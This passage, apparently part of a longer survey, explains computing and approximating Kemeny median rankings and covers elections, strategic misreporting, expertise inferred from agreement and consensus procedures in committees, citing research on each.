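The minimum is 8, for ABC. For methods that work through subsets of the options, twenty options give about a million subsets, compared with 2.4 quintillion rankings, and each further option doubles the work. De and colleagues show that finding many medians instead of one adds little to the running time of these methods, so for short lists one can report a range or an average over several medians.

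Other methods are fast when the members are similar. Bredereck (2010), in *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores*, describes algorithms whose running time is manageable, even with many options, if either the Kemeny score or the average distance between members is small. De and colleagues give a running time of about 16^a for finding medians, where a is the average distance between two members. This is less than the 2^m of the method based on sets only if a is below m/4. With 20 options, two members would have to disagree, on average, on fewer than 5 of the 190 pairs.

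Muravyov used branch and bound to build rankings from the top down. For each partial ranking, the search adds the disagreements so far to the fewest that each unsettled pair could contribute. If the sum is higher than the total for a complete ranking found earlier, no ranking that begins this way can be a median, so the search drops them all. For the group with 447,614 medians, this took about 6.4 million steps.

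#### Settling pairs in advance

For longer lists, the best approach is to settle as many pairs as possible before searching. By an old rule, if the options can be split into blocks so that each option beats every option in later blocks by majority, every median keeps the blocks in that order, and each block can be solved separately.

Phung and Hamel's 2025 paper adds a rule for single pairs. Suppose a majority prefers X to Y, but some median puts Y above X with other options Z between them. There are two ways to correct the order: move Y down to just below X, or move X up to just above Y. Either move gains the margin of X over Y. The first also loses the margins of Y over the options in between, and the second loses their margins over X. (A negative margin counts as a gain.) If either move, or a weighted average of the two, is sure to gain more than it loses, then the ranking was not a median,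 so every median must put X above Y. The test is

margin of X over Y > the smallest possible sum, over the options Z that could lie between them, of max(0, w × margin of Y over Z + (1 - w) × margin of Z over X),

where w can be any weight from 0 to 1.

In the group of seven, the margins are 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C, and 1 for C over A. Only C could lie between A and B, and with w = 0 the sum is 1. This is less than the margin of 3, so every median puts A above B. By the same test, every median puts B above C, and so A above C, although four of the seven people prefer C to A. ABC is therefore the only median, and the rule shows this without comparing any totals.

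Phung and Hamel tested their rules on random groups of ten people ranking 500 options, with the rankings drawn from the Mallows model. The higher q is, the less the people agree. The last column follows from the second because, if a share u of the pairs is unsettled, a person's tau can differ by at most 2u from one median to another.

| q | Pairs settled for every median | Largest block, old rule | Largest block, new rule | Most that a person's tau can vary |
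|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 27 | 16 | 0.006 |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 206 | 58 | 0.016 |
| 0.90 | 98.3% | 484 | 272 | 0.034 |
| 0.95 | 94.5% | 500 | 499 | 0.111 |

The rules reduce the work of computing a median most in the middle rows of the table. At q = 0.95 almost all the options remain in one block, so the search is nearly as large as before. But the rules help with scoring people in every row. Even at q = 0.95, where finding the median may be infeasible, 94.5% of its pairs are known, so each person's tau with it is known to within 0.11.

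The remaining pairs can go to an integer-programming solver, which finds the best combination of yes/no values. Each value records whether one option in a pair ranks above the other, and the solver must avoid cycles among any three options. In groups with 100 options and q of 0.85 or 0.9, Phung and Hamel's method cut the solving time by a factor of 100 to 600 on average, compared with using only a leading commercial solver and the old block rule. They also tested it on all the data sets of complete rankings without ties in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and it solved all but four within 300 seconds each. So for most real groups, computing the exact median is practical even though the problem is hard in theory.

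#### Accepting an approximation

When the exact median is out of reach, simple rankings are guaranteed not to be too bad. One is the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance. By Diaconis and Graham's bounds, its total Kendall tau distance is at most twice the Kemeny score:

total tau distance of the footrule median ≤ its total footrule distance ≤ the Kemeny ranking's total footrule distance ≤ 2 × the Kemeny score.

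A member's own ranking can also do at least as well. Copeland's method guarantees only that the total distance is at most 4 times the smallest possible, but it always puts an option first if that option beats every other by majority. De and colleagues list methods that lower this factor to 8/5 and 11/7, and one that can get as close to the minimum as desired but is too slow to be practical.

Actual results are usually far better than the guarantees. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, tested methods that split a list into blocks of at most 12 options where possible, order each block optimally and join them. The table shows averages for 100 random groups with 50 options and q = 0.9.

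| Members | Excess over the Kemeny score, blocks only | Excess with pairs settled first | Exact medians found in 100 groups, blocks only | Exact medians found with pairs settled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4% | 2.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 2.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 14 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 36 | 92 |

Small groups are the hardest, partly because they have more thin majorities. Phung and Hamel also suggest a final step to improve any approximate ranking. It divides the ranking into short segments, puts each in its best order, then repeats this with segments shifted by half their length. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of options.

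### How an approximate median distorts a person's score

An approximate ranking can have nearly the smallest possible total and still give people the wrong scores. Call the median M, the approximate ranking S and a person's ranking P. By the triangle inequality, the person's score is wrong by at most the distance between S and M. For each member, that distance is at most the member's distance to S plus their distance to M. Averaging over the n members gives

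|d(P,S) - d(P,M)| ≤ d(S,M) ≤ (total distance of S + total distance of M) / n.

Since M's total distance to the members is no larger than S's, the error is at most twice S's average distance to them. This bound can be computed without knowing the median.

Suppose someone uses BACD as the nine-person group's ranking instead of ABCD. The total distances for BACD and ABCD are 10 and 9, so the bound is 19/9, and since scores are whole numbers of swaps, no score can be off by more than 2. The two rankings are actually 1 swap apart, and everyone's score is off by exactly 1. The people with BACD now have a perfect score instead of those with ABCD. The people with ABDC used to be closer to the group's ranking than those with BADC, and are now further from it.

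The bound is useful only when the members mostly agree. If their average distance to S is a quarter of the maximum, the bound allows an error of half the maximum, and if it is half the maximum, the bound allows any error at all. Errors that large are possible. Suppose 501 people hold ABCD and 500 hold DCBA. The median is ABCD, with a total distance of 3,000. The total for DCBA is 3,006, only 0.2% higher, but an algorithm that returned DCBA would change the tau of the 501 people from 1 to -1 and that of the other 500 from -1 to 1. The small excesses in the table above therefore show that the approximate rankings represent the groups about as well as the medians do, but not that individual scores are accurate.

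Jiao, Korba and Sibony (2016), in *Controlling the distance to a Kemeny consensus without computing it*, found a sharper bound that also doesn't require the median. They write each ranking as a list of numbers, one for each pair of options, which is 1 if the ranking orders the pair one way and -1 if it orders it the other way. All rankings then lie on a sphere, and averaging the members' lists gives a point inside it. The median is the ranking with the smallest angle to this average point. If S is at an angle θ to it, then so is the median or nearer, which puts the median within an angle of 2θ of S. As long as θ is less than 90 degrees, this means that

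d(S,M) ≤ (number of pairs) × sin²θ

for every median M. The cosine of θ is easy to calculate, since it equals S's average tau with the members divided by the root mean square of the margins, each as a share of the group. For ABCD in the nine-person group, the average tau is 0.67 and the root mean square is 0.78, so the cosine is 0.86 and the bound is 6 × 0.27 = 1.6. Every median must be within one swap of ABCD, while the earlier bound allowed two. In the group of 1,001, the cosine for ABCD is exactly 1, so the bound is 0 and ABCD is certain to be the only median. For DCBA the angle is 180 degrees, so the bound doesn't apply, which is a warning not to trust it.

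On real data the bound can still be wide. Jiao and colleagues applied it to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Borda's and Copeland's rankings both had a cosine of 0.82, which guarantees only that they are within 14 swaps of every median, out of a possible 45. A person's tau with either ranking could therefore differ from their tau with a median by up to 0.62. This error is avoidable with ten options, because the method based on sets has only 1,024 sets to consider. For lists too long for any exact method, the share of pairs that Phung and Hamel's rules can settle is a better guide to how far a person's score can be trusted.

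## Would a group choose the person closest to its median ranking?

A group electing a delegate might not choose the member who holds the median ranking, even though that member has a perfect score. Coffman (2015), in *Representative democracy and the implementation of majority-preferred alternatives*, models an election in which each candidate is a ranking and the winner must follow that ranking whenever a choice between options comes up. Voters comparing two candidates back the one at the smaller Kendall tau distance from their own ranking, because that candidate is more likely to agree with them about a randomly drawn pair of options. They abstain if both are equally far away. Coffman lets every possible ranking stand as a candidate, and considers only groups whose majorities have no ties or cycles, so that each group has a single median.

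In the nine-person group, the median ranking, ABCD, beats every other ranking, although it beats BADC only 3–2, with the four people who hold BACD or ABDC abstaining. ACBD is closer to the median than BADC, but BADC is closer to the members on average, and it beats ACBD 6–3.

### A median that loses

Coffman's four-option example has four groups of voters. The table shows each group's distance from the median ranking, ABCD, and from two rival rankings.

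| Ranking held | Share of voters | Distance to ABCD | Distance to DACB | Distance to DABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 39.9% | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| BDAC | 20.0% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| ADCB | 20.0% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| CDAB | 20.1% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 2.004 | 2.798 | 2.600 |

On every pair, a majority of between 59.9% and 80% agrees with ABCD. DACB disagrees with four of these six majorities, yet it beats ABCD by 40.1% to 39.9% in a vote between the two, with the 20% who hold BDAC abstaining.

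A majority of all voters also prefers another ranking to the median, ABCD. Kraiczy, Cseh and Manlove (2023), in *On weakly and strongly popular rankings*, prove that if a ranking beats the median only among those who don't abstain, and the abstainers' own majority preferences have no cycle, then some ranking beats the median with a majority of all voters. Here the abstainers prefer B to C, so swapping those two in DACB gives DABC, which is closer than ABCD to all three of the smaller groups and wins by 60.1% to 39.9%.

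ABCD loses because it puts D last. The three smaller groups all rank D second, each below a different option. When the group votes on D against A, the voters with ADCB join the 39.9%, and A wins. Voters with BDAC do the same for B, and those with CDAB do the same for C. D therefore loses all three votes, although 60.1% of the voters rank it above two of the other three options. A candidate who moves D from last place to first gains agreement with each smaller group on two pairs and loses it on one.

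ABCD still has the smallest average distance to the voters, so the vote gives a different result from both scores. The vote depends on how many people each candidate is closer to, not on how much closer. Replacing ABCD with DABC makes the winner one swap closer to 60.1% of the voters and three swaps further from the other 39.9%.

### How many options it takes

A median can't lose a vote to a ranking one or two swaps away from it. If the two rankings differ on one pair, the vote between them is the same as the vote on that pair, and the median orders that pair as the majority does. If they differ on two pairs, people who agree with the median on both vote for it, and people who disagree with it on both vote against it. More than half of the group agrees with the median on each pair, so more people vote for it than against it.

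With three options and a median of ABC, this covers every rival except CBA, because all the others are within two swaps of ABC. The people closer to ABC than to CBA are exactly those who put A above C. They are a majority, so the median beats every rival.

With four options, the median can lose, so Coffman uses a weaker test. Ranking A covers ranking B if A beats B and everything that B beats. The uncovered set contains the rankings that no other ranking covers. If one ranking beats all the others, it is the only member. Coffman cites earlier work showing that several common voting procedures always elect someone from the uncovered set, whether people vote sincerely or strategically, so a candidate outside it has little chance of winning.

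Coffman proves that with four options the median always stays in the uncovered set. In the example, DABC beats ABCD but does not cover it, because ABCD beats ABDC, and ABDC beats DABC. (Coffman lists ABCD, ABDC, ADBC and DACB as the uncovered set. DABC belongs there too, since only DABC and DACB beat ABCD, and DABC beats DACB.)

#### When a rival covers the median

Coffman shows that the median can fall outside the uncovered set when there are ten or more options. Suppose 100 people rank options A to J and disagree only about the order within five pairs: A and B, C and D, E and F, G and H, and I and J. Forty-five of them rank the options alphabetically. The other 55 form five groups of 11, and each group keeps the alphabetical order for a different pair and reverses the other four.

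On each of these pairs, 45 + 11 = 56 people prefer the alphabetical order, so ABCDEFGHIJ is the median. But the 55 people in the smaller groups are all at distance 4 from it and at distance 1 from BADCFEHGJI, which reverses all five pairs. In an election, a candidate with this compromise ranking would therefore beat one with the median ranking 55–45. The smaller groups lose the vote on each pair because one of them sides with the 45, but they can all vote for the same candidate.

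The compromise also covers the median. Suppose that some ranking R lost to the median but beat the compromise. Then two things would have to be true:

- At least one of the five groups is at distance 4 or more from R. Otherwise all 55 people would prefer R to the median.
- At least one of the five groups is at distance 1 or less from R. Otherwise all 55 people would prefer the compromise to R.

Any two of the groups are at most 2 apart, so if one is within 1 of R, all are within 3. The two requirements therefore contradict each other, and no such R exists. Coffman's construction needs ten options because with only four disputed pairs, the smaller groups would be at distance 3 from the median and the contradiction would disappear.

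This result can also occur without rankings. Coffman notes that if a similar population votes yes or no on five spending projects, a majority supports each project, but the candidate who supports all five can't win.

#### Between five and nine options

Coffman left open whether a rival can cover the median when there are five to nine options. The same method shows that a rival can with seven, eight or nine options, if the smaller groups disagree with the median about more than the order of neighbouring options.

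Suppose 44 of 100 people rank eight options ABCDEFGH. The other 56 form seven groups of eight, and each group holds the reverse, HGFEDCBA, except that it moves a different option from A to G to the top. Every pair then splits 52–48 in favour of alphabetical order, so ABCDEFGH is the median. The group that puts A first is at distance 7 from the exact reverse and 21 from the median, and the other six groups are even closer to the reverse. So 56 people would choose a candidate with the exact reverse ranking, which disagrees with the median on every pair, over a candidate with the median ranking.

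HGFEDCBA also covers the median. For any two of the seven groups, the distance from HGFEDCBA to one plus the distance between the two is less than the distance from the median to the other, which gives the same contradiction as before. In the closest case, the sum is 7 + 13 = 20 and the distance from the median is 22. Adding a ninth option that everyone ranks last doesn't change the result.

With seven options, the construction needs nine smaller groups. If 46 people hold ABCDEFG and six people hold each of FEAGDCB, FEBGDCA, GEAFDCB, FECDGBA, GEBFDCA, GFAEDCB, GFBEDCA, GECDFBA and GFCDEBA, the exact reverse of the median again covers it. Neither construction works for five or six options, and the question remains unsettled for those cases.

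#### When the median is safe

Groups like these have a large minority around the median and a scattered majority far from it. Coffman proves that a ranking can cover the median only if there is a set of at least five pairs on which at least half the group rejects at least half of the median's choices.

Kraiczy and colleagues give a condition that is easier to check. If at least three quarters of the members agree with the median on each pair, no other ranking is closer to a majority of them. At most a quarter of all the members reject the median's order of a given pair, so they make up at most half of any majority. Reversing one or more pairs therefore can't lower that majority's total distance, so its members can't all be closer to the new ranking. Three quarters is the lowest threshold that works for every number of options. The condition isn't necessary, though, because the nine-person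 group decides two pairs by only 5–4 and its median still wins.

### Would the rule choose its own result?

To test whether a rule for combining rankings is consistent with itself, a group can use it to get a collective ranking, then use it again to choose among all possible rankings. Lainé, Ozkes and Sanver (2015), in *Hyper-stable social welfare functions*, call a rule Kemeny-stable if it ranks its original result first in the second step, when members prefer rankings at a smaller Kendall tau distance from their own. A hyper-stable rule passes the same test for a wider range of preferences, which only have to satisfy betweenness. This means that a member prefers one ranking to another if it agrees with them on everything the other does and more.

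Most familiar rules lack this kind of stability. Lainé and colleagues prove that Kemeny's rule and Copeland's method are not hyper-stable. They also prove that no scoring rule that respects unanimous preferences is Kemeny-stable. Scoring rules, such as Borda's method, give points for each place in a member's ranking.

One hyper-stable rule follows the majority relation but treats all the options in a cycle as tied. It is hyper-stable partly because it leaves so many options tied. Coffman proves that the median is always either unbeaten or in the top cycle, where each ranking can reach every other ranking through a chain of victories. In the four-option example, ABCD shares that cycle with at least nine of the other 23 rankings, so the rule would tie at least ten candidates for first place.

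In an earlier paper, from 2000, Laffond and Lainé asked which preferences over candidates would guarantee that the median beats every rival. Coffman reports that only lexicographic preferences do. A voter with such preferences compares two candidates on one consideration and turns to the next only to break a tie. Counting disagreements is not lexicographic, because several small agreements can outweigh an important one.

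### What losing the vote says about the median

Someone could take Coffman's result as evidence that the median is unrepresentative. In the four-option example, the 60.1% who prefer DABC to ABCD have an average of 3.33 disagreements with ABCD, which is more than a random ranking would average, and 2.33 with DABC. In the ten-option example, 55 people disagree with the median on four of the five disputed pairs and with the compromise on only one. These people have good reason to say that the median doesn't represent them.

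The other interpretation is that the election distorts the group's views by bundling separate questions. The voters in the ten-option example have a majority view on each pair, and the winning candidate goes against five of those views. Coffman compares this with a 2008 model by Besley and Coate, in which two parties compete over two issues and the winner can adopt policies that most voters oppose. In that model, citizens' initiatives can help by separating the issues. Ahn and Oliveros found a related problem in 2012 for voters whose view on one issue depends on the outcome of another. Coffman's voters have no such links, so bundling is enough to cause the problem.

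A result from Kraiczy and colleagues supports the bundling interpretation. They show that if no majority prefers any other ranking to a given one, the given ranking must be a Kemeny ranking. Suppose a ranking puts B above A although most members prefer A to B. Swapping the two brings the ranking closer to everyone who prefers A to B, so a majority prefers the new ranking. An unbeaten ranking must therefore agree with every majority. A majority can prefer another ranking to the median, but unless that ranking is also a median, it loses to yet another one. In Coffman's example, DABC beats ABCD, but ABDC beats DABC, and ABCD beats ABDC.

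So a lost vote is a poor reason to replace the median as the reference ranking, though it does cast doubt on whether a ranking close to the median is also close to most members' rankings. In the four-option example, the agreement index, which is the average margin as a share of the group, is only 0.33. In the eight-option example it is 0.04, and the median and its exact reverse have average distances of 13.44 and 14.56, out of a possible 28. The median in a group like this is built from narrow majorities, each made up of different people.

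The result also depends on who can stand. In the four-option example, nobody holds DABC or DACB, so if only voters can be candidates, someone who holds ABCD beats everyone who holds a different ranking. Limiting candidates to voters doesn't always protect the median, because in the ten-option example any member of the smaller groups would beat someone who holds it, 55–45.

The result also depends on how voters compare candidates, as Coffman acknowledges. Baldiga and Green's distance is the chance that two people choose differently. If voters use it, with all eleven sets of options equally likely, ABCD beats DABC by 59.9% to 40.1%, because the people who hold ADCB switch sides. It also beats DACB by 39.9% to 20.1%, with everyone else indifferent. Counting the pairs that two rankings order differently fits other cases better. For example, Lainé and colleagues suggest reading a ranking as an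 assignment of equally important tasks to people, so that a mistake in first place is no worse than one in last.

### Misreporting a ranking to move the result

A member who wants the group's ranking to be close to their own may get a closer result by reporting a false ranking. As noted earlier, a lie under Kemeny's rule can't move the result from one unique median to another that is between the honest result and the liar's true ranking. That leaves lies that improve some pairs for the liar and worsen others. Athanasoglou (2014), in *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria*, counts such a lie as successful if it brings the result closer to the liar's true ranking in Kendall tau distance.

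With three options and an odd number of members, no such lie works under Kemeny's rule. With four options, Athanasoglou gives an example in which five people hold DCBA, DACB, BDAC, CBDA and ABCD. The median is BDAC, at distance 3 from the first person's ranking. If that person reports CBDA instead, the majority on C and D reverses, and the median becomes CBDA, at distance 2 from their true ranking. The lie works because the majorities form a cycle. The median of the true rankings goes against the 3–2 majority for C over B. After the false report, the median goes against the majority for A over C instead, so it agrees with the person's true ranking on both pairs.

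Lying is harder to prevent when people coordinate. According to Athanasoglou, Bossert and Storcken showed in 1992 that with at least four options, no rule that can produce every ranking can both prevent coalitions from gaining by lying and satisfy extrema independence, a condition that limits how the result responds to certain changes in extreme rankings. Under Kemeny's rule, coalitions can gain by lying even with three options. Suppose two people hold ABC, three others hold CBA, CAB and BCA, and the tie-breaking rule chooses BCA from the medians ABC, BCA and CAB. If one person with ABC and the person with CAB both report ACB, it becomes the only median, and the distance from each of their true rankings to the result falls from 2 to 1.

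#### The price of a rule that nobody can cheat

For years it was unclear whether any reasonable rule could stop even one member from gaining by lying about their ranking. *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* (Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers, 2025) presents the first rules that do this for any number of members and options, apart from trivial ones such as letting one member decide everything. Under these "semi-dictator" rules, one member's ranking becomes the group's, except at a few fixed pairs of neighbouring places, such as first and second, where the other members decide the order.

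At least one place has to separate any two of these pairs of places, or the semi-dictator can gain by lying. Suppose the other members decide the order of places 1 and 2 and of places 3 and 4. If the semi-dictator's ranking is ABCDE and the only other member's is BADCE, the result is BADCE, at distance 2 from the semi-dictator's ranking. But if the semi-dictator reports ACBDE, the other member prefers A to C and B to D, so the result is ACBDE, at distance 1 from the semi-dictator's true ranking. With ten options, the others can therefore decide at most three of the 45 pairs, and with four options only one.

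A rule that treats all members alike would be fairer, but Athanasoglou and colleagues found lie-resistant rules of this kind only in small cases. With three options, Kemeny's rule resists lies if it breaks ties suitably. For two people and four options, a computer search found a rule that resists lies and respects unanimous preferences, but it ranks one designated option as low as it can. The researchers suspect that no such rule exists in general.

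Their most relevant result for choosing a representative concerns rules that always adopt some member's own ranking. If such a rule treats all members alike, then in at least some groups of a given size someone can gain by lying, provided that the size is even and there are at least three options, or that it is a multiple of three and there are at least four options. The second case covers the nine people with their four options, so any rule that treats them alike and adopts one of their rankings can in principle be manipulated by lying.

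These theorems show that a successful lie is possible for some set of rankings, but in many actual groups no one can lie successfully. In the nine-person group, only the two 5–4 majorities are close enough for one person to reverse. The people who disagree with those majorities already vote against them, and no one person can create a cycle by changing their ranking. So under Kemeny's rule, none of the nine can bring the result closer to their own ranking by lying.

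## The scores applied to real people: experts, committees and elected representatives

Nobody can check whether the nine people's rankings are right, so their scores only show who is typical. Researchers who study experts, committees and politicians can sometimes check more, because they know the true order or have asked voters how satisfied they are. Almost none of them measure closeness by distance to the Kemeny ranking, so their results test the general idea of judging people by closeness to a group more than they test that score.

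### Experts and the true order

Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, asked 70 undergraduates to rank items in eight tasks. Six were general knowledge tasks with ten items each, such as putting American holidays in calendar order. In the other two, the students predicted the final order of the 32 National Football League teams in 2010 and the order in which contestants would leave the television show *Survivor: Nicaragua*. The students rated their knowledge of each topic beforehand and their confidence in each answer afterwards.

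The researchers measured accuracy by the Kendall tau distance between a student's ranking and the true order. To estimate expertise without knowing the true order, they fitted a model that works as follows:

1. Each item has a position on a line, and this position is the same for everyone.
2. Each person perceives each position with a random error. Some people's errors are typically larger than others'.
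3. Each person ranks the items in the order in which they perceive them.

Fitting the model to all the rankings gives an order for the group and a typical error size for each person, whereas the Mallows model gives everyone the same accuracy. Reversing two items that lie far apart on the line takes a large error, so the estimated error size would probably be larger for the person who ranks the items ACBD, against an 8–1 majority, than for someone who ranks them BACD, against a 5–4 majority. In this respect the model resembles average distance to the members more than distance to the median.

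The table shows how strongly each measure of expertise correlated with accuracy. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and a negative value means that people the measure rated as more expert tended to be less accurate.

| Task | Self-rating before | Confidence after | Expertise inferred from the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Holidays | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Countries by area | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
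| Constitutional amendments | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| US cities by population | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Football teams | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| World cities by population | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| *Survivor* contestants | -0.09 | -0.09 | 0.40 |

The inferred expertise did better than the students' self-ratings in every task. The comparison is a little unfair for *Survivor*, because all but one of the students gave themselves the lowest rating, which left almost nothing to correlate. The measure also only ranks people within one task, so it can't show whether the best of the 70 students is any good.

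*A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (Lee, Steyvers and Miller, 2014) extended the work to 23 data sets. When 26 students put 44 US presidents in order, the correlation was 0.95. The lowest correlation among the general knowledge tasks was 0.47, for ranking materials by hardness. In three of the four prediction tasks the correlation was about 0.85, although the students' predictions were generally not much better than chance. The football task appears in both papers, with a correlation of 0.72 in the first and about 0.85 in the second, so its size probably depends on details of the model. The same laboratory did both studies and used some of the same data sets, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

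Neither study scored anyone by distance to the Kemeny ranking. But Lee and colleagues attribute their model's success to closeness to a group ranking. They explain that many students who knew the true order gave similar answers, and the model inferred that such close agreement was unlikely to be luck. They expect a version of Borda's method that gives more weight to people near the group's ranking to do about as well as their model, but they didn't test one.

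#### Why agreement can indicate accuracy

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, derive the link for yes/no decisions. Suppose one person is right with probability p and another, independently, with probability r. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

pr + (1 - p)(1 - r).

Now compare two people, right with probabilities p and q, with the same third person. Their expected rates of agreement differ by

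(p - q)(2r - 1).

The more accurate person agrees with the third person more often if r is more than one half, and less often if r is less than one half. If r is exactly one half, agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

A more accurate person may agree with individual members only slightly more often than a less accurate one does. Someone who is right 90% of the time agrees with a person who is right 60% of the time on 58% of questions, and someone who is right 70% of the time agrees with that person on 54%. If nine other people are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 73% of the time, and comparing the two with this majority widens the gap from 4 percentage points to 9. This is a reason to prefer distance to the median over average distance to the members when looking for experts, provided that the members' errors are independent.

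Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four sets of real decisions. The last column gives the rank correlation between people's accuracy and their average agreement with everyone else.

| Decision | People | Cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this mammogram call for further tests? | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Is this skin lesion a melanoma? | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
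| Will this political or economic event happen? | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of these two cities is larger? | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The question about cities is the closest to a ranking, because each answer orders one pair of options. Average agreement with other people therefore corresponds to average distance to the members, and agreement with the majority corresponds to distance to the median. Both kinds of agreement correlated with accuracy in all four data sets. Kurvers and colleagues also chose the people who agreed most with others on some cases and checked their accuracy on other cases. Between 20 and 30 decisions were enough to pick out people who did well. A ranking of eight options contains 28 pairs, but these give less information than 28 separate decisions, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

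The method depends on the group being right more often than not. In the nine-person group, if the true order is ABCD, each person's distance to the median equals their number of errors, so the correlation between the two is 1. If the true order is BACD, the correlation is 0. If the true order is BADC, the correlation is -0.73, and the people with the worst scores are the only ones with no errors. The earlier estimate from the Mallows model gave about a 42% chance that the true order isn't ABCD.

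A larger group removes this kind of uncertainty but not errors that most members share. In the data of Kurvers and colleagues, people who agreed with others were not more accurate on cases where the majority was wrong. Lee and colleagues warn of the same problem with widespread false beliefs, and with topics where different cultures have different justified answers. In a few of the 2014 tasks, including ordering the ten commandments, the group's inferred ranking was clearly worse than those of a sizable part of the group, so someone who knew more than the group would look less expert by this measure.

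Scientific American's *Hive Mind* describes one remedy, the economist Drazen Prelec's method of also asking people how many others agree with them. Kurvers and colleagues explain that the method favours answers that are more popular than people predict. For example, if 40% of a group put B above A but the members expected only 25% to do so, the method favours B. This is because people who know an unobvious fact usually also know that most others don't. No study here has used the method to build a whole ranking.

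A good score on one ranking is also stronger evidence that the ranking is accurate than that the person is competent. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, simulated groups of people who gave independent answers without any shared bias, either as numbers or as choices from a list. Answers that agreed more were always more accurate on average. They also came from more competent people, but this link ranged from very weak to very strong. It was weak when people differed little in competence, because someone in the minority had then probably just been unlucky. In six experiments with 1,197 people in total, participants also inferred accuracy and competence from agreement, and trusted agreement less when the sources shared a bias.

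Inferring expertise from agreement is less necessary when past results are available. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, report that forecasters' past accuracy is the best predictor of their future accuracy.

### Committees that ask the farthest member to revise

Some committees use closeness to the group to change people's rankings instead of judging the people. In 2002, Enrique Herrera-Viedma, Francisco Herrera and Francisco Chiclana designed a procedure that does this without a human moderator:

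1. Each expert states their preferences, and the procedure works out each expert's ranking and a collective ranking.
2. It measures how far each expert is from the collective ranking and how much the experts agree overall.
3. If agreement is below a set level, it advises the experts who are farthest away to raise or lower particular options.
4. The experts revise their preferences and the procedure starts again.

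The distance here compares the options' positions in the two rankings, so it is more like the footrule than Kendall's distance. Herrera-Viedma, Alonso and colleagues (2007), in *A Consensus Model for Group Decision Making With Incomplete Fuzzy Preference Relations*, adapted the approach to experts who leave some comparisons out. Their method estimates the missing comparisons from the ones the expert made, so part of the expert's distance from the group can come from these estimates.

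Who has to revise depends on the measure. In the nine-person group, the people whose ranking is BADC would have to revise if the committee used distance to the median, and the person whose ranking is ACBD would have to if it used average distance to the members.

Xue, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying consensus of rankings based on q-support patterns*, offer a score that doesn't use distance. A person's score is the share of their ordered pairs that at least q members of the group also hold. If q is 5, a bare majority of the nine, this is the share of pairs on which the person agrees with the majority. ABCD scores 6 out of 6, BACD, ABDC and ACBD score 5, and BADC scores 4. If q is 6, two thirds of the group, the two narrow majorities no longer count, and everyone scores 4 out of 6 except the person with ACBD, who scores 3. Raising q from 5 to 6 therefore changes the lowest scorer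 from BADC to ACBD.

#### The objection that this rewards conformity

A procedure like this pressures people for disagreeing, even when they have good reasons. If the group uses Kemeny's rule, it also does not need this pressure to reach a decision. When a member reverses x pairs to agree with the median, the median's total distance to the members falls by x. By the triangle inequality, no other ranking's total can fall by more than x, so the median is still a median. The revisions raise the group's measured agreement without changing its choice.

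In the nine-person group, if the two people with BADC switch to ABCD, the agreement index rises from 0.67 to 0.81. Someone who saw only the final rankings might conclude that the experts had independently reached similar views. The revised rankings would also be useless for identifying the accurate experts, because agreement is evidence of accuracy only when people reach it independently.

*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* found that social influence can lead to herding, which lowers the crowd's performance in some cases. Asking the member farthest from the group's ranking to move closer could therefore do harm, especially if that member is the only one who knows something important.

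In defence of these procedures, Cabrerizo, Pérez and colleagues point out in *Group Decision Making* that consensus once meant full agreement, which groups often can't reach. "Soft" measures let a group stop earlier, with some disagreement left. A later model by Herrera-Viedma, Wu, Dai and others, listed among the selected publications in Academia Europaea's *Enrique Herrera Viedma*, looks for the smallest changes that bring the group up to the required level. Suppose the nine people need an agreement index of 0.7. If one person with BADC switched to ABDC, the order of only one pair would change and the index would rise to 0.704. Asking both people with BADC to adopt ABCD would change four pairs in total.

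Another reply is that people who revise after a discussion may have learned something. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people at an event to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had groups of five discuss four of the questions until they agreed on answers. Delaware Public Media reported that the average of these groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the same number of independent individuals' answers.

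This is good evidence for discussion but weak evidence for the 2002 procedure, because the participants estimated numbers instead of ranking options, and they talked to one another. The procedure can advise an expert to move an option without giving a reason. Smaller changes reduce the pressure on dissenters, but the same people still face it. A committee could keep most of the benefit by asking the member whose ranking is farthest from the group's to explain it before anyone revises, and by saving the original rankings for any later judgement about who is expert.

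If the committee is choosing something its members will have to live with, accuracy matters less and acceptance more. A member who gives way on one pair so that everyone can support the result isn't making a mistake. The conformity objection is strongest when the group wants to find out what is true.

### Voters and their representatives

Political scientists call the closeness between citizens and politicians congruence. They usually compare positions on a left–right scale, but Reher's *Explaining cross-national variation in the relationship between priority congruence and satisfaction* (2015) compares priorities, which are closer to rankings. The data come from surveys of voters and candidates in all 27 EU countries at the time of the 2009 European election. Both surveys asked for the country's three most important problems, in order of importance.

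Reher scores each citizen by how important the country's candidates considered that citizen's concerns. This score has the same structure as average closeness to a group's members, with the candidates as the group and the citizen as an outsider, though it isn't a Kendall distance. Citizens whose concerns the candidates shared were more satisfied with how democracy worked in their country.

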